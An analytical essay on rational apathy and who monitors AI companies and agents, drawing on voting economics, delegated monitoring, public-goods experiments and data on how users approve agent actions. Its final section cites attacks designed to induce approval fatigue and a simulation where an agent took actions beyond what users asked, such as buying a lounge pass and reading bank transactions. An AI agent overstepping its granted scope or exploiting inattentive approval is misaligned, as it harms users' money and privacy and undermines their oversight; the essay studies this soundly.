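# Rational apathy and the oversight of AI companies and agents: do people have reason to watch, and who watches for them?

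## Why ignoring AI companies can be rational, and why watching may be cheap

Rational apathy is the choice not to monitor something, or not to act on it, because the expected personal gain is too small to justify the time, effort or money required. Rational ignorance is the choice not to learn about something for the same reason. Economists and political scientists developed these ideas to explain why voters know so little about policy, and corporate lawyers use them to explain why small shareholders rarely read what a company sends them before a vote. The ideas are now relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI systems for a very large public. Some of these systems are AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running code on a user's behalf. Carelessness at one of these companies could hurt many people,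 each perhaps only a little. If each person has too little at stake and too little influence to justify spending an evening finding out what the company is doing, the public will scrutinize it little, even where everyone would gain from more scrutiny.

Critics of that argument reply that it overstates the time and effort watching takes. People learn a lot about AI from the news and from using it, mostly without trying, and passing on a complaint takes seconds. A public that looks idle may only be waiting for a reason to act. The disagreement matters in practice because if ordinary people will not watch AI developers, somebody with a larger stake or a budget has to do it for them.

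### The sum each person faces

Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) applies to voters the economic rule that an act is worth doing if its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. The return on political information is the gain from backing the right party, but a voter collects that gain only if their own vote decides the election. In an electorate of millions, this is so unlikely that even a trivial cost outweighs the return, however much the voter has at stake. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a reasonable response to a large democracy and does not show that someone is a bad citizen.

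For someone thinking about scrutinising an AI company, the rule says to go ahead only if

p × B > C

Here p is the probability that one person's effort decides whether oversight succeeds, B is what that person gains if it does, and C is what they give up to make the effort.

Suppose someone could spend ten hours reading a developer's safety documents and writing to a legislator about them. If their time is worth $30 an hour, the cost C is $300. Suppose also that successful oversight would be worth $10,000 to them, and that their letter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether oversight succeeds. Their expected gain is $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent.

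The numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that small adjustments would change little. To break even with the same benefit, the letter-writer would need a 3% chance of being decisive, or the cost would have to fall to a tenth of a cent, the value of about an eighth of a second at $30 an hour. The calculation includes only the person's own benefit, however. A risk of catastrophe, or concern for other people, would make B far larger.

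Suppose 10 million people face the same choice. If they all put in their ten hours, their time costs $3 billion in total, and if that secures the oversight, they gain $100 billion. Each comes out $9,700 ahead. But each would gain another $300 by staying at home while the others did the work. This is free-riding, which means leaving a shared task to others because one gets the benefit either way. Downs attributed it to the indivisible benefits of a well-informed electorate, which reach informed and uninformed citizens alike. Governments solve the problem for public goods such as national defence by taxing everyone. Downs saw no such solution for political information, because people can't measure how well informed a citizen is or agree on how much each should know.

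Mancur Olson generalised the point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and each contribution matters less, so large groups with a common interest often fail to organise unless members get something private for joining or somebody compels them. Small groups organise more easily because one member may have enough at stake to take on the whole effort alone. This is the difference between a diffuse interest, which is spread thinly over very many people, and a concentrated interest, which is large enough for a few parties that each has reason to act alone.

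Apathy therefore favors developers and their investors, who have a concentrated interest in the rules they will have to follow, over users of AI, who have a diffuse interest in careful development. Downs argued that a vote-seeking government will give extra weight to people who care intensely about one policy and to people who can pay to inform and persuade others. But some groups with concentrated interests are not on the developers' side, such as insurers that would have to pay for an AI accident.

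### From voters and shareholders to users of AI

The voter gives up because their influence is negligible, but a small investor would give up even with perfect influence if checking on the borrower cost more than their whole stake. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, imagined 10,000 investors who each put $100 into a $1 million loan, where finding out how the borrower's business is really doing costs $200.

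People who use AI products are both customers and citizens. As customers, they pay a small subscription or nothing, and losing one of them hardly affects the company. As citizens, they can each cast one vote and perhaps write a letter. The argument for rational apathy is weaker when people check the work of their own AI agents. A user who catches an agent booking the wrong flight gets the entire benefit and doesn't depend on anyone else to catch it. But each user has reason to let others monitor the company's conduct, such as how it tests its models or guards them against theft.

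The economist Bryan Caplan extended this reasoning from votes to beliefs in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He starts with expressive voting. Since a single vote almost never changes the result, a voter loses nothing by using it to feel good, for instance by showing loyalty to a group. Caplan adds that false beliefs about public matters also do little harm to the person who holds them, and he calls this rational irrationality. A shopper with wrong ideas about fruit goes home with bad fruit, but a voter with wrong ideas about monetary policy gets the same policy as everyone else, so he can keep believing whatever is most pleasant.

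A person with no particular stake in the AI industry loses nothing by holding a mistaken view of how dangerous AI is. Their view may depend more on what fits their politics, or on whether it makes them sound clever or unhinged, than on the evidence. Someone who owns shares in a chipmaker has a small financial reason to worry less about the risk. Even an employee of an AI company can reason that their own work adds almost nothing to the danger but earns them a salary. Only a few people, such as the heads of the companies and some senior politicians, make decisions that clearly affect the outcome.

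This extension is shakier than Downs's original argument. It shows that individuals lose little by being wrong, but not in which direction they will err, and expressive motives can feed alarm as easily as complacency. Those motives can also lead people to act, since a person who enjoys denouncing a technology company gets that enjoyment regardless of p.

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. He focused on companies, which have every incentive to release more powerful models, and states, which have the legal tools but fear driving innovation elsewhere. He does not name ordinary users, though they also have much interest and little leverage. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, returned to the "mismatch between leverage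 and interest" and praised a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, for challenging the passivity of people and governments towards AI. The governments he describes know about the problem but hold back because they are competing with one another, which is a different explanation for inaction from Downs's.

### The case that watching costs little

Millions of people vote and many follow the news, though hardly anyone would vote if the inequality were the only consideration. *A New Standard of News Quality* (Zaller, 2003) calls this the well-known trouble with Downs's argument, that it proves too much, and repeats the political scientist Thomas Schwartz's remark that a voter is more likely to meet a mugger on the way to the polls than to swing the election. Downs had allowed for some of this. A rational person may become well informed because they expect a very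 close race, want to persuade others or lobby, or enjoy it. Enjoyment probably explains a lot of reading about AI. When it at least offsets the effort of reading, C is zero or less, and the inequality holds however small p is.

People also get much of their information as a by-product of doing other things. Downs wrote of a stream of "free" information that reaches people through talk with colleagues, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio. People also learn about AI by using it every day. Without setting out to audit a chatbot, an office worker who relies on it will find out that it invents references.

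Other people do some of the remaining work. Zaller drew on Downs's later book for the idea of subsidised information, which parties, unions and business groups provide by studying complicated questions at their own expense and broadcasting the results. Each group is biased, but the biases are mostly known. He cited Arthur Lupia's study of five complicated California ballot initiatives, in which voters who knew only where the opposing groups stood did nearly as well as voters who knew the details. Similarly, a voter can form a usable opinion of an AI bill from knowing that developers oppose it and a consumer group they trust supports it. This shortcut fails when the voter cannot tell who is behind a message.

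Each person doesn't need to know much, either. Some formal models of elections suggest that when learning a little takes almost no effort, a large electorate of barely informed voters can pick the better option, because their independent pieces of information add up. Their information doesn't add up this way if everyone has heard the same misleading story.

Downs would not have accepted all of this. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes a passage from his book in which the rational citizen does not use even all the free information available, and his article points out that merely absorbing facts takes time. The arithmetic partly supports him. At $30 an hour, ten seconds spent sharing a post about an AI company cost about 8 cents, which is still some eighty times the expected gain in the example above. So speed alone does not make public scrutiny worthwhile for people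 who care only about their own return. It has to be pleasant, happen as part of something else they are doing, or have a better chance of making a difference than one letter among millions. A post that a journalist notices may well have that better chance.

The strategy of waiting for alarms comes from the study of the US Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of overseeing government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators continuously inspect agencies for trouble. In fire-alarm oversight, they respond to complaints and write laws that make complaining easy, for example by requiring regulators to hold public hearings. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which scholars had accused of neglecting its duty, had chosen the more effective method. Patrols spend time on conduct that breaks no rule, and they still miss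 violations because they cover only a small sample.

An alarm is useful only if the response to it changes something. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concluded that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is far from ideally designed for it.

*Changing Concepts of Democracy* (Schudson, 1998) gives the citizen a similar role. Its "monitorial" citizen scans the headlines instead of studying the issues. Schudson compared such people to parents at a swimming pool, who seem to be doing nothing but will move at once if a child is in trouble. He noted that people already rely on inspectors to make sure milk is safe, and nobody calls them negligent. On this account, someone who skips ninety-nine stories about AI and responds to the hundredth would still be a good citizen.

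### What an alarm has to have behind it

This works only if somebody warns people and the harm is of a kind they can still undo after the warning.

*The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (W. Lance Bennett, 2003) challenges the first assumption. Replying to Zaller's proposal that the mass media should work like a burglar alarm, it argues that news organisations raise alarms most readily when officials quarrel in public, and pass over stories that are too complex to tell or too expensive to investigate. The absence of an alarm may therefore mean that all is well or that nobody looked. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones, that watchdog groups follow them less closely, and that the state-level press is shrinking. Any AI law that depends on a state agency for enforcement is subject to the same weak scrutiny. Many failures at an AI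 company would also have no victim in a position to complain, since users have no way of noticing, for example, that the company skipped a safety test.

Alarms also go off for no good reason, so a public that reacts only to alarms will sometimes react strongly to the wrong thing. Bennett gives the example of American television in the early 1990s, which filled with reports of violent crime while the murder rate was falling. Politicians responded with "three strikes" laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, often for fairly minor offences, with little demonstrable effect on crime.

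The second assumption, reversibility, is more troublesome for AI. Schudson's parents can pull the child out of the water. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall a model once strangers have copied the files that make it run. Just Security's essay describes a dilemma that David Collingridge identified about half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible or reversible, but Chesterman doubts that this is easy either, since it can mean acting too late to prevent the harm.

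A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI* described the oversight of prominent AI models as a process in which the bad behaviour happens, the public brings it to the company's attention, and the company then tries to stop it. The post's author replied that this was not quite the main point and that the underlying paper's concerns extend beyond the most advanced models. The comment is still an accurate description of fire-alarm oversight, which works far better for a chatbot that misbehaves in front of its users than for a theft of model files that nobody outside the company hears about.

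### Paying someone else to watch

Where alarms are not enough, the remaining option is delegated monitoring, in which one body checks on behalf of many so that each does not repeat the work. Diamond set out the condition for this in a model of banks from 1984, which his 1996 article restates in simpler form. Delegation pays when

K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

K is the cost of one check, and m is the number of people who would otherwise each have to make it. D is the cost of delegation, roughly what it takes to keep the delegate honest. S is the saving from monitoring compared with no monitoring.

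In Diamond's example, the 10,000 investors would spend $2 million if each made the $200 check, twice the size of the loan. Without checks, they can make the borrower pay only by threatening to shut the business down whenever it pays too little, and they have to carry out the threat even when the business really has had a bad year. These shutdowns happen one time in five and destroy $1 million of value each, so monitoring saves $200,000 on average. A single monitor is therefore worth having if its check and the cost of keeping it honest total no more than $200,000. People often state the idea more loosely, comparing the cost of one check with that of many, but by that test a monitor would be worth having even if it cost nearly $2 million, nearly ten times what it saves.

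Delegation adds the term D because the monitor knows things that the investors do not, and they cannot verify that it did the checking. Diamond's bank deals with this by lending to many different borrowers and owing its depositors fixed sums, so that it suffers if it neglects its loans. In the 1996 version, the banker must also earn enough profit to have a reason to do the job properly.

AI companies have many millions of users, so it isn't feasible for each user to check them separately. A monitor acting for all of them is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs, which should be easy to achieve where the possible harm is serious. Funding the monitor is harder, because a bank recovers the cost of monitoring from the interest it charges, whereas a body that makes AI safer benefits people who have paid it nothing. If an institute spent $50 million a year watching companies with 100 million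 users, it would cost 50 cents per user, but few users would send in the money unasked. Overseers can free-ride too, since every legislator may want more oversight but prefer that a colleague do it.

Concentrated monitors, meaning bodies with enough stake, skill or funding to scrutinise AI developers when individuals do not, may also be dishonest. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a similar concern about delegation, on which scholars are split. Some assume that expert officials will use their knowledge to mislead the legislators who appointed them, so delegating means giving up control. Others point to how much oversight legislators carry out. Among monitors of AI developers, newspapers, insurers and government institutes have different funders and can fail in different ways.

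### Opinion, attention, salience and action

Evidence on whether the public watches AI companies often mixes up four things, and the theory's predictions are not the same for all four.

| | What it is | Where it shows | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | What people say they think | Polls | Nothing, since stating a view is almost free |
| Attention | What people notice and spend time on | Readership, web searches | Little, beyond what is free or enjoyable |
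| Salience | How much an issue weighs in what people do | The reasons behind a vote or a purchase | Low for a diffuse interest |
| Action | What people do | Cancellations, complaints, votes, contract terms | Rare when it is costly, unless the stake is concentrated |

A poll in which most people want stricter rules for AI is not evidence against rational apathy. If people read heavy news coverage closely and then did nothing about it, that would count against rational ignorance but not against apathy. An action is stronger evidence of salience the more it demands of people, so giving up a tool that one's work depends on is much better evidence than deleting an app when an equally good one is readily available. A concentrated monitor can act even when the issue has no public salience, as when an insurer rewrites a policy that none of the people it affects will read.

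## Whether a risk of catastrophe makes scrutiny worthwhile

The letter-writer in the earlier example stood to gain $10,000 from better oversight of AI companies. That figure may be far too low if advanced AI could kill them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, roughly the chance that it ends humanity, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. People make an effort to avoid much smaller risks to their lives, so perhaps rational apathy stops applying when the possible loss is this large.

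US government agencies use the value of a statistical life to price small changes in the risk of death. They estimate it mostly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

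If a life is valued at $13 million, cutting someone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $130,000 to them, thirteen times the benefit in the earlier example. But their letter still has only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether oversight succeeds, so their expected gain is about one cent, while the ten hours still cost $300. Even if oversight would save them from certain death, the expected gain would be only $1.30. The risk of catastrophe raises everyone's stake without changing anyone's influence. To break even on a $130,000 benefit, the letter-writer would need about a 1 in 430 chance of being decisive. A committee chair in Congress or a senior engineer at an AI company might have that chance, but hardly anyone else does.

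The $130,000 figure is probably too high, because agencies derive the value from much smaller risks and many people could not raise that much. A lower figure would only weaken the selfish case for scrutiny.

### Counting other people's lives

The result changes if the letter-writer cares even slightly about strangers. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan made this argument about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. These effects roughly cancel, so a vote is worth about as much to a public-spirited person in a large country as in a small one. In *Voting* (2008), Gelman conceded that it is irrational to vote in the hope of a $300 tax cut, but not necessarily to vote to help the whole country.

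If cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $130,000 to each of 330 million Americans, it is worth about $43 trillion in total, and a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about is worth $4.3 million. The $300 is then justified if the letter-writer values a stranger's welfare at just 0.00007 of their own, which is like being willing to give up 7 cents to spare a stranger a $1,000 loss.

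But nobody has measured the chance that a letter matters. Statisticians can estimate how often one vote would break a tie because elections have a rule for counting votes, but no rule sets how many letters change a bill or whether the bill then changes what a company does. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected social gain falls to about $4,300 and the weight needed rises to 0.07. Some people do give every stranger in the country that much weight, but it is no longer a trivial requirement.

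A cut of one full percentage point is also generous. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. A one-point cut would therefore mean eliminating all three dangers. Shulman and Thornley claim that a large package of government programmes would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since some people would survive, the average American's chance of dying would fall by 0.055 points.

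| Chance of mattering | Cut in each American's risk of death | Expected gain to oneself | Expected gain to all Americans | Weight on strangers needed to justify $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 point | 1.3 cents | $4.3 million | 0.00007 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 point | 0.001 cents | $4,300 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.055 points | 0.07 cents | $236,000 | 0.0013 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.055 points | 0.00007 cents | $236 | 1.3 |

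In the last row the letter-writer would have to care more about strangers than about themselves, unless they also count people in other countries.

The table assumes that the letter pushes in the right direction. Suppose that someone picks the safer of two AI bills 60% of the time and that the wrong bill does as much harm as the right one does good. Their letter then does a fifth as much good on average, and every weight in the table becomes five times larger. So a person who acts out of concern for others also has a reason to become informed that a purely selfish person lacks.

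Altruism therefore defeats the theoretical argument for apathy under some plausible assumptions but not others. Even when it does, people may not act. Most people surely give strangers' welfare a weight of more than 0.00007, yet most have never written to a legislator about AI. They may think their influence is close to zero, or doubt that the danger is real. They may also have better ways to spend ten hours on the public good, since the same reasoning supports working on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

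### Experiments in which groups face a shared disaster

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people will pay to avert a disaster that threatens a whole group. Milinski and colleagues, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

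Five of the ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. The students seem to have responded to the size of the risk, and they had good reason to. If the group reached the target, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the 90% groups clearly stood to gain by cooperating, and half of them still missed the target, though most came close.

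In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a further sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, though neither was binding.

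| Chips needed | Loss to each player if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference to what players gave, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much effort would prevent it. The inequality from the theory of apathy explains why. When a group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 15 each, the tenth player's 15 chips determine whether the group prevents the disaster. They cost that player €6 and save them €15. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point.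 That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5 cents that every chip pays, but a chip costs €1 once the cheap ones have run out. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they all want the group to buy it but nobody wants to pay for it. In the groups with an uncertain requirement but a fixed loss, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged.

Uncertainty does less harm when people can see what others do and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with groups of six, in which players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group's fund fell short of the required amount. Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, while groups told only that the requirement lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance.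 That was still far better than in the one-round game, though here even a small fund had some chance of being enough.

AI risk looks much more like the games with an uncertain requirement, because nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, or how much safety work would be enough. In other ways the games are too optimistic as a model of public scrutiny. The players knew that the danger was real, agreed on what counted as helping, and could see what the others gave. No player made money from the danger. The groups were also tiny, with no more than 11 players even in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. One person's failure to contribute can make a group of ten miss a known target, but it will almost never change the outcome in a public of 330 million.

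The experiments probably apply better to the AI companies themselves, since only a handful are at the frontier. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little and that it may be more careful than its rivals. An agreed limit that everyone could verify might make their position more like the game with a known target.

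### What a whole society should pay

Jones asked how much a country should spend on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe if it could decide as one person. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If each life is valued at $10 million, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

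Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion a year in the United States) in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, typically where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The calculation places no value on future generations. For comparison, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

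In the model, spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the answer would be 0.3, and the model would recommend spending nothing.

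However, the baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the model's own value of life. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to count one year of lost consumption but the benefit of ten years of spending. Counting all ten years of lost consumption would lower the baseline test from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. At a 5% risk of extinction, the test would give 1.5, and some spending would still be worthwhile. Spending may well still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or safety work is more effective than Jones assumed, and the percentages of GDP look too high.

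Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a simpler route. They propose ten years of programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters for less than $400 billion. On cautious assumptions, including a value of only $7 million per American life, cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. This comparison does count the full cost, but the 0.1 points is their judgement. Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can learn little from the total about what scrutiny of AI companies would achieve.

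These calculations apply to a government, which can make everybody contribute. Shulman and Thornley write that even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope that their government does more. Spending $310 billion a year comes to about $940 per American. Even on Jones's assumptions, someone who donated their own $940 would get far less than a cent's worth of added safety for themselves. A person can therefore rationally support a tax for AI safety and refuse to donate.

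### Do people round small risks down to zero?

The polling evidence does not fit very well with the simpler explanation that people neglect AI risk because they treat any small probability as zero. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a YouGov poll in which 17% of respondents thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. It also quotes an estimate that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. These results date from around 2023 and come from separate surveys with different questions, so they show only roughly how belief and worry compare. Still, many people apparently gave the danger a substantial probability without changing how they lived.

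*Effective AI Outreach* treats this gap as a sign that people haven't absorbed what they believe, and that outreach could therefore work. Rational apathy is another possible explanation, since worry is unpleasant and doesn't help someone who can't affect the outcome. Respondents may also have called extinction "somewhat likely" without meaning much by it, because they had nothing to lose by saying so.

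*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that psychological barriers keep people from engaging with the risk of extinction, and recommends that campaigners talk about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, people may be less likely to act on the risk of extinction than on these smaller harms.

People have more reason to round down the chance that their own effort matters than any other probability. In the worked example, this is barely a mistake for a selfish person, whom it costs about one cent, but someone who cares equally about everyone gives up an expected $4.3 million by doing the same.

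### When there is no second alarm

The public can safely wait for an alarm only if it can still undo the harm afterwards. An AI catastrophe on the scale that Jones considers would leave nobody to respond, so any useful scrutiny has to come earlier, when the evidence is weaker and the public has less to be angry about.

Smaller accidents might warn people of a catastrophe. Hurlstone and colleagues tested a similar kind of warning by giving players better information about the danger halfway through some of their games. When the new range for the amount needed to avoid the loss was still wide, from $84 to $156, groups had a 38% chance of avoiding it, no better than the 42% without a warning. A narrower range of $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups given the narrower range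 paid the $132 that would have made them safe, though on average this would have taken less than $2 more per player.

An AI accident would probably resemble the vague warning. It could show that a system can deceive its operators, for instance, without showing how close disaster was. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that a warning may go unnoticed, and that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop.

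Even a clear warning is of little use if nobody is ready to act on it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change has to exist before the opportunity arrives. The group was asking for donations when it made this argument, but the point is sound. Legislators can pass a bill within weeks of a scandal if someone has already drafted it, but training people to inspect an AI company takes much longer.

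The lack of a second alarm is therefore a serious objection to relying on public outrage, so somebody has to fund scrutiny before the public is frightened enough to demand it.

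## How closely people watch their own AI agents

People who supervise their own AI agents can't excuse inattention by saying their influence is negligible. Many agents ask permission before they run a command, delete a file or spend money, and the user can stop the action by refusing. If people still approve these requests without reading them, the likely reason is that reading them takes effort, not that people are free-riding, since nobody else will read the requests for them.

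Programmers adopted agents first, and most of the evidence is about programmers. In 2026 similar products reached the general public. In September OpenAI launched Dots, whose tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). The same month, Meta revealed Muse, an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December. Plus users in the United States can now also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

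### When reading a request pays

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, reading each request properly takes 20 seconds, and one action in 10,000 would cost the user $500. Reading every request takes about 33 minutes a day and avoids an expected loss of $5. At the $30 an hour used earlier, those 33 minutes are worth about $17, so reading everything leaves the user about $12 a day worse off. Only someone who values their time at less than $9 an hour would gain from reading everything.

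Reading a single request takes 17 cents' worth of the user's time and avoids an expected loss of 5 cents. Reading would be worthwhile if it took less than six seconds, if the chance of a mistake were above 1 in 3,000, or if the loss were above about $1,700. The table repeats this calculation for other requests, assuming that a 20-second check always catches the mistake.

| Request | Chance of a mistake | Loss to the user | Expected loss | Worth checking? |
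|---|---|---|---|---|
| The routine request above | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 5 cents | No |
| An action the user can undo in ten minutes | 1 in 10,000 | $5 | 0.05 cents | No |
| An unusual request | 1 in 100 | $500 | $5 | Yes |
| Permanent deletion of valuable files | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2 | Yes |

Irreversible actions usually carry a larger potential loss, and the user has to check them in advance. With reversible actions, the user can let the agent run and review the results once at the end of the day. Five minutes of review costs $2.50, which is worthwhile if the user can then reverse more than half of the $5 expected loss.

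Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify about a million actions by its customers' agents, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, someone with 100 requests a day would need to read roughly one of them.

Users have trouble telling which of an agent's requests need a closer look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the approval prompt was uninformative in 31 of them. Prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

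### What users do when an agent asks

The largest measurements come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time of the February study asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of that rise may be because wary users gave up on the product early, leaving fewer of them among the experienced users.

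Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because if only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of them. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which is better evidence of how closely they watch. A plan determines a long stretch of work, so a minute spent reading one oversees much more of that work than a minute spent on a single command.

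Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. But the stakes were just as low at the start, so they don't explain the decline. It looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some of the decline could be reasonable learning, because 50 harmless requests are evidence that the next one is harmless too. But they are very weak evidence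 against a danger that turns up once in 10,000 requests.

Anthropic published the August figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. Surveys by academic researchers suggest a milder version of the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. They found that 48% read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, by their own account. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

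About 77% of these practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which roughly fits a sensible weighing of effort against risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a pattern that fits less well. Of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported no such knowledge. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People seem to respond much more readily to an alarming request than to general knowledge that agents can be dangerous.

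Rational apathy therefore explains part of this behaviour. It makes sense to skip routine requests, but not to miss a plainly dangerous command after an hour of clicking, unless paying attention has become much more tiring by then. Developers also influence how tiring it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that companies design agents to present their work on the agent's terms, leaving users to approve one prompt after another just to keep the agent working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. Such attacks would be most dangerous once the user had stopped reading.

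### Consumers with an assistant

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published data on how often users of Dots or Muse read what they approve. The nearest substitute is a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

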